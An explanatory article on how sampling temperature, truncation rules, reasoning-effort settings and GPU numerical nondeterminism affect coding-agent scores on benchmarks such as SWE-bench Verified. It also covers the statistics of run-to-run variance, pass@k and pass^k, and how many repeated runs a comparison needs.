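# How sampling temperature and reasoning settings change AI agent benchmark scores

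## Temperature, reasoning settings and agent benchmarks explained

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. An AI agent combines a language model with a program that lets it act on a computer by running commands, searching files and editing code. Researchers and companies measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check of whether each attempt succeeded. They usually publish the result as a single percentage beside the model's name, but that percentage also depends on the temperature, a number that controls how random the choice of each word is, and on how much reasoning the model writes before it acts.

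### From token scores to a chosen token

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, which in a current model can hold more than 100,000 entries. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it with the temperature T included, which in slightly simpler notation is:

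p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position.

Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0:

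| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes how likely tokens are relative to each other, but not their order. The ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens is exp((z_i − z_j)/T), where z_i and z_j are their logits. If the first token's logit is 1 higher than the second's, the first is about 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1, 7.4 times at 0.5, and only 1.6 times at 2. At 0.1 the ratio passes 22,000. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. The formula would divide by zero at exactly 0, so software treats a temperature of 0 as a request for greedy decoding.

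In experiments with GPT-2, a model from 2019, Holtzman and colleagues found that methods that seek the most probable text, such as greedy decoding, tend to produce bland, repetitive passages. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. Sampling from the full distribution produced text that drifted into incoherence. They attributed the incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together probable enough that sampling picks one fairly often.

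Truncation rules cut off that tail before the draw and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they again sum to 1. Three are common:

- **Top-k** keeps the k likeliest tokens. With k = 2, the example above loses its third token at every temperature.
- **Top-p** keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the example keeps two tokens at temperature 1 (0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91) and all three at temperature 2.
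- **Min-p** keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the example keeps two tokens at temperature 0.5 and all three at temperature 1.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because the number of suitable next words varies from one to hundreds, so no single k suits every position. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p, which is meant to hold up better at high temperatures. One of its examples is a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. At the higher temperature, top-p raises this only to 38.2%, because it keeps so many other words. Min-p removes everything except "light" and "sunlight", which raises the probability of "light" to 80.9%.

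The rainbow example also shows that temperature and truncation interact, and the order in which the software applies them matters. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, note that three widely used programs for running open models (Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang) apply the temperature first, while llama.cpp by default truncates first. With the temperature first, the truncation rule is applied to probabilities that are already flatter. Across ten models, they found that raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the median number of tokens surviving truncation at each step from 2 to about 90,000 with top-p at 0.9, but only from 1 to 14 with min-p at 0.1. So a model at temperature 2 behaves very differently depending on its truncation setting, which a benchmark report may not mention.

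The last of the decoding settings, after temperature and the truncation rule, is the seed, the starting value for the random number generator. In the example, suppose the generator produces 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. At temperature 1 this falls in the second token's range (0.67 to 0.91), and at temperature 0.5 it falls in the first token's (0 to 0.87). The same seed can therefore give different text at two temperatures, and it does not make the outputs of two different models match. A seed can make one model repeat itself under identical settings if the token scores are also identical, but in practice they often differ slightly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) attributes this to limited numerical precision, parallel computation, hardware-specific optimizations and the way a server batches requests together. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical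 difference can swap their order and change the text even under greedy decoding.

### Reasoning models, effort levels and token budgets

A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers or takes its next action. Google and Anthropic call this "thinking". According to OpenAI, one response from its reasoning models can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which users pay for but do not see. When run as agents, many current models also reason between commands, so the reasoning recurs throughout the task.

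A model generates reasoning tokens the same way as all others. It scores the possible tokens, converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, and draws one. Temperature therefore affects both the reasoning and the answer, and because the reasoning is usually much longer, most of the random draws happen there. Roush and colleagues measured the effect on competition mathematics with six open models. With top-p at 0.95, the models solved 42.4% of problems at temperature 0.6, 37.5% at temperature 1 and 27.4% at 1.3. Greedy decoding also did poorly, at 30.6%, because the models often got stuck repeating themselves. Between 50% and 61% of the greedy reasoning chains on this and a second set of mathematics problems ended in a loop. These were small and mid-sized models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest systems.

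A separate setting controls how much a model reasons. Providers offer it as either a named level, called reasoning effort, or a token budget. OpenAI's effort levels, from lowest to highest, are "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max", but individual models accept only some of these. With a token budget, the user requests a specific number of reasoning tokens, such as 10,000.

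*Effort*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low effort level, Claude still reasons about sufficiently hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level. Lower effort also means fewer and terser tool calls (requests by the model to run a command or some other function), so an agent on low effort may look at fewer files and reason less about each one.

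A reasoning level's name also does not stand for a fixed amount of thinking, so there is no reason to expect "high" to mean the same amount on two different models. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the Gemini levels as relative guidelines with no guaranteed token count. Defaults also differ between models. A request that leaves effort unspecified runs at "high" on Claude Opus 5 and at "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5.

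A token budget uses the same unit for every request, but providers do not enforce it exactly. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the budget, which must be at least 1,024 tokens, as a target that the model may stop well short of. Google Cloud's *Thinking* gives a range of 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and calls the limit soft. Both providers are also moving away from budgets. Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject them in favour of effort levels, and Google introduced named levels with Gemini 3.

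The hard cap on output length is separate from both controls and cuts the response off when it is reached. The cap counts reasoning tokens too, so a model can use up its whole allowance before it starts its answer. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. An evaluator who sets the cap too low will record failures that are poor evidence of the model's ability.

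Effort and temperature also enter the process at different points. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that its system writes the chosen effort level into the prompt. The level therefore changes the scores z_i, as any other instruction would. Temperature changes only how the scores at a given step become probabilities. Holding one setting constant therefore does not hold the other constant.

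### A coding agent at work on SWE-bench Verified

Most of the experiments on these settings use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the original SWE-bench team. Each problem comes from a real GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Human annotators checked that the description is clear, the tests are correct and the problem can be solved with the information given.

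Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, explains that the agent starts with the issue text and the code from before the fix, as a maintainer of the project would have. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. To compare models, SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately plain scaffold that gives the model only a command line.

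Suppose the issue is about a date parser that crashes when it receives an empty string. The model writes some reasoning and then a command that searches the code for the parser. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output, usually called the observation, to the conversation. The model computes its next response from everything so far (the issue, its own earlier text and the observation). It might open the relevant file, write a short script that reproduces the crash, change a few lines, and run the script again. Eventually it submits its changes as a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove.

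Two groups of tests then check the patch. The first group failed before the original developers fixed the bug and should now pass. The second group passed before the fix and should still pass, which catches patches that fix the bug but break something else. The task counts as solved only if both groups pass, with no partial credit.

A rollout is one such attempt, from first prompt to final answer. Bjarnason and colleagues, who call it a trajectory, collected 60,000 of them with 1.88 million tool calls in total, or about 31 per rollout. Every response feeds into all the later ones, so an unusual token early on can send the agent to a different file and from there to a different fix. Rollouts contain so many tokens that some departure from the most likely path is hard to avoid. If a rollout has 10,000 generated tokens and each has a 99.99% chance of being the most likely one, the chance that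 all of them are is only about 37%. Most departures are harmless because many phrasings of a thought lead to the same command, but Roush and colleagues point out that a single malformed command can end the attempt.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because, as its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, results increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw during training. This is a serious problem for measuring how well a model programs, but a smaller one for comparing a model with itself at two temperatures. Even in that comparison, a model that has memorised a fix may react less to a change of temperature than it would on a new problem.

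### What a published score describes

A run is one pass over the whole benchmark, with one rollout per task. Leaderboards usually list the share of tasks solved in a run as pass@1. Strictly, pass@1 is the expected value of that share over all possible random draws. If an agent solves task i in c_i out of m attempts, the natural estimate of pass@1 is the average of c_i/m over all tasks, which equals the average score over m complete runs. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most researchers set m to 1. Two related measures are pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which counts it only if all k succeed.

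A published score reflects a model together with its scaffold, decoding settings and reasoning level. Results under the same benchmark name can also differ in their tasks and scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results cover 484 of the 500 problems, and Epoch AI substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are free to download) on their own machines can choose all these settings. A customer of a commercial provider can choose the scaffold and usually a reasoning level, but several providers of leading models now reject or ignore any temperature the customer sends. This makes it impossible to test every model on a leaderboard with the same settings. How much this matters depends on how far scores move when the temperature or reasoning level changes, compared with the differences between models on leaderboards.

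## What probability theory predicts for pass rates and repeated runs

An agent's benchmark score varies from run to run even when the settings stay the same. An experiment on temperature or reasoning effort has to separate the effect of the setting from this variation, so it helps to know in advance how large the variation should be. A simple model predicts most of it. The model assumes that, under fixed settings, the agent solves task i with some probability p_i, independently of the other tasks.

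### The spread between identical runs

In a single run, task i adds 1 to the count of solved tasks with probability p_i and 0 otherwise. The variance of that outcome is p_i(1 − p_i). It is 0 for a task the agent always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time. Variances of independent outcomes add up, and the score is the count divided by the number of tasks N, so the run-to-run standard deviation is

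σ = √(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / N

For a benchmark of 500 tasks, σ is largest when every p_i is 0.5, which makes the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) 125 and σ 2.2 percentage points. If half the tasks are certain to succeed or certain to fail and the other half have a p_i of 0.5, σ is 1.6 points.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find a mix of tasks that would produce a measured σ. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median σ of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is what the formula gives for an agent that has an even chance on 225 of the 500 tasks and gets the same result every time on the other 275. σ can't be calculated from the average score alone. An agent that solves the same 250 tasks every time averages 50% with a σ of 0, while an agent with an even chance on all 500 has the same average but a σ of 2.2 points.

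Independence is a reasonable assumption when every rollout starts in a fresh environment with its own random draws. It would not hold if a provider had an outage or swapped the model halfway through a run, because many tasks would then fail together and the real spread would be larger than the formula gives.

The standard deviation of scores from several benchmark runs is an imprecise estimate of σ. If the true σ is 1.5 points, ten runs will give an estimate anywhere between about 0.8 and 2.2 points in 95% of experiments. Task-level results give a much more precise estimate. If the agent solves task i in c_i of m rollouts and p̂_i = c_i/m, the estimate of σ² is the average of m/(m − 1) × p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) over the N tasks, divided by N. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) simulated both methods with 100 tasks at p = 0.5 and five runs. The estimate based on run scores had about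 500 times the variance of the task-level one. These settings favour the task-level method, but the factor is still about 30 at p = 0.1.

### The exact benchmark and the tasks it stands for

σ measures the error in an agent's score on one exact set of tasks. Someone who wants to know how well the agent fixes software in general faces a further error, because the benchmark could have contained 500 other issues. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has separate names for the two targets. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second.

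Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a large imagined population. The variance of a single-run score then has two parts:

Variance of score = (Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p)) / N

Var(p) measures how much the success probabilities differ between tasks, and the other term is the run noise. For tasks scored as pass or fail, the two terms always add up to s(1 − s), where s is the expected score. The standard error is therefore √(s(1 − s)/N), which is 2.2 points for a 50% score on 500 tasks. This error comes entirely from the choice of tasks for the agent that solves the same 250 tasks every time, and entirely from run noise for the agent that flips a coin on every task. The formula therefore gives the right error bar for a claim about software issues in general, but usually one that is too wide for a claim about these 500 tasks.

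Repeating every task K times divides the variance from run noise by K but does not change Var(p), the variance in success probability across tasks. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(p) is 1/12 and the run noise for a single run, the mean of p(1 − p), is 1/6. Two runs per task remove a third of the total variance, four remove half, six remove five ninths, and the reduction approaches two thirds as K grows.

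Both formulas assume that the tasks are separate draws from the population. Questions about the same text passage, or bugs from the same repository, tend to succeed or fail together. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a correction for every pair of tasks in the same group:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/N²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i is the score on task i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks that share a group. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so ignoring the grouping could also understate the uncertainty of general claims based on it. However, twelve groups are too few for the correction to be reliable. Neither problem affects comparisons limited to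 those 500 tasks.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, part of the task-sampling error cancels, because a benchmark with unusually hard tasks lowers both scores. Miller recommends taking the difference in scores on each task and computing the standard error from those differences. This reduces the variance by 2 Cov(p_A, p_B)/N, where the covariance measures how much the two agents' success probabilities, p_A and p_B, rise and fall together across tasks. If the two probabilities vary equally across tasks with a correlation of 0.5, and there is no run noise, the variance of the difference falls by half. Run noise does not cancel, because each agent has its own random draws.

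Wang measured how much pairing helps, using question-level results from more than 100,000 pairs of models. As a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference was about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For two agents near 50% on 500 tasks, that is 2.2 points, compared with 3.2 for an unpaired comparison. After pairing removed most of the effect of shared task difficulty, run noise usually contributed more to the standard error than task sampling did. Wang's example on SWE-bench Verified compares two training methods that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). The task-sampling part of the standard error was about a sixth of the run-noise part. Averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from a marginal 1.7 standard errors to a clear 3.5. Repeated runs should be similarly valuable when comparing one model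 at two temperatures, because that comparison also has the same model on both sides.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1 depends only on the average of the p_i. Pass@k and pass^k also depend on how the probabilities are spread across tasks, so estimating them takes several rollouts per task. With c_i successes in m rollouts of task i, the unbiased estimators are

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(m − c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

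pass^k = (1/N) Σ [C(c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The fraction in the first line is the share of all possible groups of k rollouts that contain only failures. The fraction in the second is the share that contain only successes.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the unbiased estimator of pass@k for a benchmark of 164 short Python functions. They drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. They also warned that putting the observed success rate p̂ into 1 − (1 − p̂)^k gives a biased estimate. If an agent solves a task in 3 of 10 rollouts, the unbiased estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92, while the biased formula gives 0.83. On average, the biased formula underestimates pass@k, and p̂^k overestimates pass^k.

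*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) later introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to follow a company's rules every time, not just once in several attempts. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had had a success probability of 0.61, pass^8 would have been only 0.61^8, or about 2%. The agent must therefore have succeeded almost every time on a fair number of tasks and been unreliable on the rest, which the 61% alone does not show.

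Neither estimator works for k larger than m, so for those values a researcher has to assume a shape for the distribution of the p_i. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With five trials per task, its estimates track a reference based on 80 trials.

The m rollouts also have to be independent attempts at the whole task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how counting unit tests as rollouts distorts the score. One submission that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a "pass@5" of 0.98, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.00, although neither has solved its task.

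### What temperature can change while pass@1 stays still

Suppose an agent at a low temperature always solves one task and never solves another. At a higher temperature it sometimes slips on the first and sometimes stumbles on a fix for the second, so the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4:

| Success probabilities | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | σ for 500 tasks, half of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
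| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 points |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.2 points |

Suppose raising the temperature increases the success rate on one task from 0 to 0.4 and lowers it on another from 1 to 0.6. Average pass@1 stays the same because the gain equals the loss. With four independent attempts, the chance of at least one success (pass@4) rises from 0 to 0.87 on the first task and falls only from 1 to 0.97 on the second. The chance that all four attempts succeed (pass^4) rises only from 0 to 0.03 on the first task and falls from 1 to 0.13 on the second. The two settings would tie on a leaderboard that lists only pass@1, but a developer who can test four candidate patches would prefer the higher temperature, and one who needs the same task done correctly every time would prefer the lower one.

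The gap between pass@2 and pass^2 is exactly twice the mean of p(1 − p) across tasks, or 2Nσ², where p is a task's success probability, N is the number of tasks and σ is the standard deviation of the single-run score. On 500 tasks, a σ of 1.5 percentage points implies a gap of 22.5 points. A temperature change that widens this gap therefore also makes single-run scores noisier.

The table shows what is possible, but probability theory cannot determine whether a given model behaves that way. A higher temperature might also lower every p_i, or raise most of them. Chen and colleagues observed the trade-off in 2021 in a model with 679 million parameters, whose best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. That model wrote single functions in one go, so coding agents need separate measurements.

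The same reasoning undermines the common idea of setting the temperature to 0 to make evaluations more precise. Miller advises "Don't touch the thermostat!" and gives the example of a true/false test where, at temperature 1, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every probability above 0.5 becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. This removes the run noise but triples Var(p) from 1/12 to 1/4. More runs could have averaged away the run noise, but they can't reduce the added variance. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the average score. If the probabilities are initially spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average rises from 67% to 75%.

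Wang found a similar trade-off in real data from CRUXEval, a benchmark of short questions about what a piece of code does. Most of the error came from task sampling at temperature 0.2 and from run noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Miller's rounding picture is too simple for agents, because choosing the most likely token at each of several thousand steps may not lead to the most likely outcome. An agent could solve a task nine times out of ten at temperature 1 and still fail it at temperature 0. An evaluator who switches to temperature 0 for a more precise score may therefore be measuring different behavior.

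### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents, or one agent at two temperatures, each complete n runs of the same benchmark. Each average has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the difference between them has one of σ√(2/n). By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 of these units, which happens only 5% of the time when nothing has really changed. For a real difference δ to clear that bar 80% of the time (a statistical power of 80%), it has to lie another 0.84 units above it. Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

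n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the cost. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of runs for the lowest, median and highest σ in their experiments:

| Real difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
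| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Since σ cannot exceed 2.2 points on 500 tasks, 20 runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point difference even in the worst case. If changing the temperature also changes σ, the sum of the two variances replaces 2σ².

One run per setting is too few to reliably detect small differences. With σ at 1.5 points, the difference between two runs of one unchanged agent has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and one pair in twenty differs by more than 4.2 points. Comparing more settings makes the problem worse. If someone tries five temperatures with one run each and temperature has no effect, then on average the best and worst scores will still differ by 3.5 points, and the best score will be 1.7 points above the agent's true average.

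The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed and that σ is known. Normality is reasonable for a sum over hundreds of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested it in 12 configurations and found a significant departure in only one, although with ten runs per configuration the test was weak. If σ must be estimated from the same two runs per agent, the critical value for significance rises from 1.96 to 4.30. The small numbers at the bottom of the table therefore hold only if a good estimate of σ is already available, for instance from task-level results.

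All of this concerns differences on the exact benchmark. Miller gives a more general formula for the number of tasks N, which also covers claims about similar tasks:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)²(ω² + v_A/K_A + v_B/K_B)/δ²

Here v_A and v_B are the two agents' averages of p(1 − p), K_A and K_B are the runs per task, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference p_A − p_B. Setting ω² to 0 gives back the formula for n. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6.

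Changing the temperature can make ω² large even if the average stays the same. In the example with two kinds of task, the probability falls by 0.4 on one kind and rises by 0.4 on the other, so ω² is 0.16. With 500 such tasks, the choice of tasks alone would give the measured difference a standard error of 1.8 points.

### How much repeated running can buy

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two parts of the variance for real models. The study first appeared in June 2026, and its authors have since revised it substantially. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, with two different prompts and five runs of each, for a total of 15,840 judged answers. They write the variance of a score over R runs as

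Variance = (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N

where σ_b² is the variance between problems (Var(p) above) and μ_w is the average variance within a problem (the mean of p(1 − p)). Going from one run to infinitely many can reduce this by at most a factor of 1 + μ_w/σ_b². They call this factor the variance ceiling. Its median was 1.34, and it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. The width of a confidence interval goes with the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the one that gained most.

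The gain is so small because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, and repetition adds nothing on those.

The ceiling applies only to claims about new problems. For the 99 problems themselves, the variance is μ_w/(NR), which keeps falling with more runs. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, with a 95% interval 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for these 99. Pooling all 495 answers as if they were independent gives an interval 8.6 points wide, which is wrong for both purposes. The intervals for new problems were too wide to separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking.

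These numbers do not transfer directly to coding agents. Zhou and colleagues used one benchmark at a configured temperature of 0.3, with a single answer per problem and no tools, and they say that multi-turn and tool-using settings need separate treatment. (Their summary figures exclude one of the 16 models, o4-mini, which did not accept a temperature setting.) They expect more within-problem variance on benchmarks with more problems of middling difficulty, and the formulas suggest that agents have more of it. An agent that solves 35% of 500 tasks with a σ of 1.5 points has a within-problem variance (μ_w) of 0.11 and a between-problem variance (σ_b²) of about the same size. Its ceiling is 2.0, so repetition could narrow the interval by up to 29%.

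### More tasks or more runs

For a claim about tasks in general, a fixed number of rollouts always gives a more precise estimate when used on new tasks than on repeats. The within-task part of the variance, μ_w/(NR), depends only on the total number of rollouts, while the between-task part, σ_b²/N, falls only when N grows. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves the same result for rewritten versions of a coding task, where the variance for a fixed number of agent runs is lowest when each run uses a new version. For the agent with the 35% score, 1,000 rollouts give a standard error of 1.5 points if they cover 1,000 tasks once, 1.9 points for 500 tasks twice, and 3.6 points for 100 tasks ten times.

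This assumes that new tasks cost nothing, which is far from true of software issues that people have to check by hand. If a problem costs c_p to produce and one attempt costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues find that the best number of runs per problem is √(μ_w c_p/(σ_b² c_g)). On their benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, and five runs are optimal at a ratio of about 88. They think the main reason to repeat runs is to learn how much of the variance is within problems and how much is between them, which a single run cannot show. Two or three runs give a rough estimate. From two runs on half the problems, they could predict the ceiling on the other half with an average error of about 0.25. That error is large because the median ceiling is only 1.34, and a ceiling of 1 means that repetition gains nothing.

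More runs are the better choice when the tasks are fixed. For example, someone comparing two temperatures on SWE-bench Verified is limited to its 500 tasks, and if the question is which setting scores higher on that benchmark, run noise is the only error. More runs are also needed for pass@k and pass^k, whose estimators require at least k rollouts of every task. Even for more general claims, a paired comparison of two similar agents loses little precision by repeating tasks instead of adding new ones, because the error from task sampling is often small.

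Extra rollouts also don't have to be spread evenly across tasks. A task that the agent always solves contributes no run noise, so repeating it doesn't reduce the variance of the score. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) applies the classical rule of Neyman allocation, which assigns rollouts in proportion to √(p_i(1 − p_i)), where p_i is the agent's probability of solving task i. If half the tasks on a benchmark have certain outcomes and the other half have a 50% pass rate, this rule assigns every rollout to the uncertain half and halves the variance for the same total number of rollouts. Nobody knows the p_i beforehand, so the practical version uses some of the rollouts for a pilot covering all tasks and allocates the rest based on the pilot's results. The final score must still weight every task equally, or the uncertain tasks would dominate it.

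## Experiments that run the same agent many times

The formula for σ requires each task's success probability, which only repeated runs can provide. In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues published one of the largest sets of repeated runs of coding agents. They ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 rollouts.

### Ten runs of twelve configurations

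The twelve configurations combine three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperatures. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized general model from Alibaba, and DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further as a coding agent. Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, is also specialised for coding agents. One scaffold, nano-agent, is a minimal program that the researchers wrote, so none of the models can have been trained on it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview was trained inside it.

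Each model ran once at the temperature its developers recommend (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2) and once with greedy decoding. The researchers hosted the first two models on their own GPUs and reached Devstral-2 through Mistral's commercial service. A fault in one scaffold or one server program is therefore unlikely to explain a spread that appears in all twelve configurations. These are the standard deviations over ten runs, in percentage points:

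| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 | Ratio of variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Because ten runs give only a rough estimate of σ, much of the variation in the table could be chance.

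The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was smallest, at 2.2 points, for Qwen3-32B in nano-agent at temperature 0.6. It was largest, at 6 points, for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0, where the runs solved between 60.6% and 66.6% of the tasks. These gaps are larger than the standard deviations but mostly reflect the same spread, because the best and worst of ten draws from a normal distribution lie about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average. More runs would tend to widen the gap. Bjarnason and colleagues also cite a team that trains coding agents and independently found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points on the same benchmark.

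The ten runs also show how much an agent gains from retries. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1 had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0.2 was more consistent, with 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures. Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym gained the most from retries, even though it used greedy decoding (temperature 0). It solved 35.4% of tasks on an average attempt, and allowing five attempts added 24.9 points, which means that its runs were not identical.

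### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers. Its outputs still differ because computers round, and because servers process many requests together.

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and the computer rounds after each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model's token scores are the result of a huge number of such sums. Most evaluators run models in BF16, a 16-bit format with so few digits that it stores 1.00012 as exactly 1, according to Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*

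Rounding makes results differ between runs only if the order of the additions changes. Yuan and colleagues repeat the common explanation that the order changes because a GPU's many parallel threads finish unpredictably. Thinking Machines disagree, arguing that when a model generates text, the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, almost never add numbers in order of arrival. To check, they repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time.

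The order of additions changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests for which a server computes the next token at once. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums on its own. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum across several cores and combine the partial results, which changes the sequence of roundings. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't see or control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of differences. Evaluators who run a model on their own server face the same problem if they process many rollouts in parallel, because the batch size then depends on how many rollouts are generating tokens at once.

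These tiny changes matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first setup and "have" in the second, and everything after that word depended on it.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on mathematics and programming problems that a model answers in one response. They ran four small models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. With BF16, a 16-bit number format, more than 90% of its answers to 500 mathematics problems diverged somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% with FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps more digits. The standard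 deviation of its score on those problems was 1.0 points with BF16 and 0.1 with FP32.

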